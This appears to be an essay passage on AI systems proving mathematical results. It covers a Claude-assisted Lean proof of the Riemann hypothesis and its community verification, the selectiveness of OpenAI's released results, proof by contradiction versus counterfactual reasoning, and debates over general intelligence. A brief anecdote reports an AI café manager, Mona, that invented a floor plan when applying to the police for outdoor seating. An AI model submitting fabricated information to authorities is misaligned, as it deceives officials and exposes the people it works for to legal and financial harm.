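Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis in 1859. Yates (2026) explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that it concerns how the prime numbers are spread out. A standard formula estimates the number of primes below a number *x*, and the hypothesis implies that the error grows hardly faster than the square root of *x*. For primes below a million, for example, the error is about 130, compared with a square root of 1,000.

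In August 2026, an unreleased version of Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but improved a bound on a related problem, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026). In October, OpenAI released a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement in which the error only has to stay below *x* raised to some fixed power less than 1. Human experts have since worked through that proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis that he had found with Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean code.

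A day later, the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. The community had checked four things:

1. The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, where experts had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same result.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared them.
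4. The proof is valid. Several separately written programs checked it, including two that come with their own proof that they cannot accept a false one.

In 2023, readers disagreed over whether one of GPT-4's proofs was wrong or had merely skipped an easy step. Checks like these make such a dispute unlikely.

This closely resembles the case Bubeck imagined. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions of the argument ran to more than 250,000 pages, so Alpöge released only the code. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein has been writing a guide for human readers with the help of AI models. The November 22 version, described in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), had 265 pages and still depended on 13 statements that it did not prove outright. On November 25, a group at Anthropic, again working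 with Claude, posted a Lean proof of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. People may therefore understand the proof sooner than the first version suggested.

Unlike the case Bubeck imagined, this one had a human collaborator. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the announcement, in which Alpöge writes that he had the idea of combining two approaches that worked in a simpler setting, and that he found the right place to try something similar for the primes. After that, he writes, Claude "far outpaced" him. He singles out Claude's suggestion of linking about √*X* copies of a construction called a theta lift to study primes up to *X*. He says that this detail alone would make mathematicians fall out of their chairs.

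By contrast, most of the hundreds of results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt, according to Torres. They are better evidence of what a model can do without expert guidance, while the Riemann proof shows what a model and an expert can achieve together.

### Known techniques and new answers

The models could not have copied these answers, because no one had published them. Most mathematicians thought the unit distance conjecture was true, so their writing about it would, if anything, have misled a model.

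The models relied heavily on published techniques. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) includes mathematician Roman Sauer's response to the October results. Sauer's favorite trick is to replace a geometric space with a related object from another field. He found this trick, and two papers that use it, in OpenAI's "deeply creative" solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". Mathematicians also carry techniques from one problem to another. Wu and colleagues had suspected that GPT-4 often used narrow procedures that did not transfer, but that description doesn't fit what Sauer saw.

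djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, writes that the leading AI systems have recently become superhuman at finding solutions to open mathematical problems. A skeptic could reply that they mainly find counterexamples, which a fast machine might reach by trying many cases. But only 21% of the results in OpenAI's October release (78 of 372) were counterexamples, according to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*. Most were general proofs.

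A better objection is that the results were selected. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so the 372 results cover 9% of them. Leech and colleagues report that 63% of the 372 were full solutions, or about 6% of all the problems posed. Successes drawn from thousands of attempts show the best a model can do, but they are weak evidence of how it would do on a problem that someone else picks.

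The Riemann hypothesis is much less open to this objection because people had named it in advance. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky making this point. Bubeck, for example, named the hypothesis in his interview. In July, forecasters expected a proof in the 2040s, and a week before the announcement they still expected one around 2035.

### Reasoning from a false assumption

Mathematics does involve one kind of reasoning about conditions that do not hold. In a proof by contradiction, a mathematician assumes the opposite of the desired conclusion and shows that this leads to something impossible. The classic example is the proof that no fraction equals √2:

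1. Assume that √2 = *a*/*b*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers with no common factor.
2. Then *a*² = 2*b*², so *a* is even. Write it as 2*c*.
3. Substituting gives 4*c*² = 2*b*², or *b*² = 2*c*², so *b* is even too.
4. But then *a* and *b* have 2 as a common factor, which contradicts the first step.

The first step is false, as anyone who has studied mathematics knows. The proof works only if the reasoner treats that step as true for two more steps and draws exactly the conclusions that follow. A model that kept reasoning from the known fact instead, as some did when a syllogism had an unbelievable conclusion, could not complete the argument. Long proofs routinely argue by contradiction, so a model that can write them must be able to reason from a false premise for many steps.

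This ability covers only part of what the changed-rule tests measure, so a model could prove new theorems and still place furniture incorrectly on a rotated map. Proof by contradiction is a standard procedure with many examples in the training text, which contains few chess games with the knights and bishops swapped. In Wu and colleagues' terms, an open problem is a new question *x* under the usual conditions *w*.

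A proof by contradiction also needs the false assumption to contradict a known fact, but counterfactual reasoning has to avoid contradictions. Someone who asks where the Eiffel Tower would be if Paris were in Italy has to decide which facts to give up and which to keep.

Answering a causal counterfactual also requires abduction, Pearl's first step, which means inferring a hidden circumstance such as the caterer's delivery fee. A theorem is not about a particular event, so proving one does not require this inference. The new proofs therefore provide little direct evidence about abduction.

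### Work that nobody can check automatically

Proofs and computer programs are also unusually well suited to reinforcement learning, because software can check them. Wiblin argues that AI improves fastest where this kind of feedback is plentiful, so he gives more attention to messy tasks such as running a business.

In one of his examples, the company Andon Labs put an AI manager called Mona in charge of a café in Stockholm. Mona hired two baristas and arranged the electricity and broadband. It also ordered 120 eggs for a café with no way to cook them, and invented a floor plan when it applied to the police for outdoor seating. In two months the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. Many cafés opened by people also fail, and the models have improved since Wiblin recorded this account in July 2026. But ordering the eggs was a simple failure to think ahead to what would happen once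 they arrived, and there was no proof checker to reject the order.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They do not dismiss the mathematics, since they call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. Their position implies that we cannot safely infer a model's judgment about a business or a policy from its ability to prove theorems.

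### Two readings of the "Sparks" paper

The original claim can be read as early but right. Bubeck and colleagues described GPT-4 as an early and incomplete version of a general system, and Bubeck named an achievement that he thought would settle the matter. Later models did it within about three years. The unit distance result supports this reading especially well because it came from a general-purpose language model. But GPT-4 itself failed Bubeck's test, and developers have since added a great deal of reinforcement learning, so the 2026 proofs are good evidence that Bubeck was right about where language models were heading and much weaker evidence that GPT-4 was already reasoning generally.

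The other reading is that a system with such uneven abilities does not have general intelligence, however well it performs at its best. *OpenAI says 70% to 80% we’re to AGI* (Buntz, 2026) contrasts several positions from before the year's major proofs. Marcus called language models "deeply flawed imitators" and said they often have problems with tasks unlike those they were trained on. One of his examples was a model that draws five hands when asked for three. His preferred example of good AI is AlphaFold 3, which only predicts the structure of proteins. The new proofs count heavily against calling the models mere imitators, but they do not answer his complaint about unevenness.

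Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, accepted that complaint in part. He told an interviewer that he was "70 to 80% there" on whether AGI had been reached, and that he expected it within a couple of years, though it would still be "jagged". Jensen Huang, the head of NVIDIA, said AGI had already arrived. His standard was an AI agent that could create a billion-dollar app, even if the app's success was brief. He put the chance of 100,000 such agents building a company like NVIDIA at zero.
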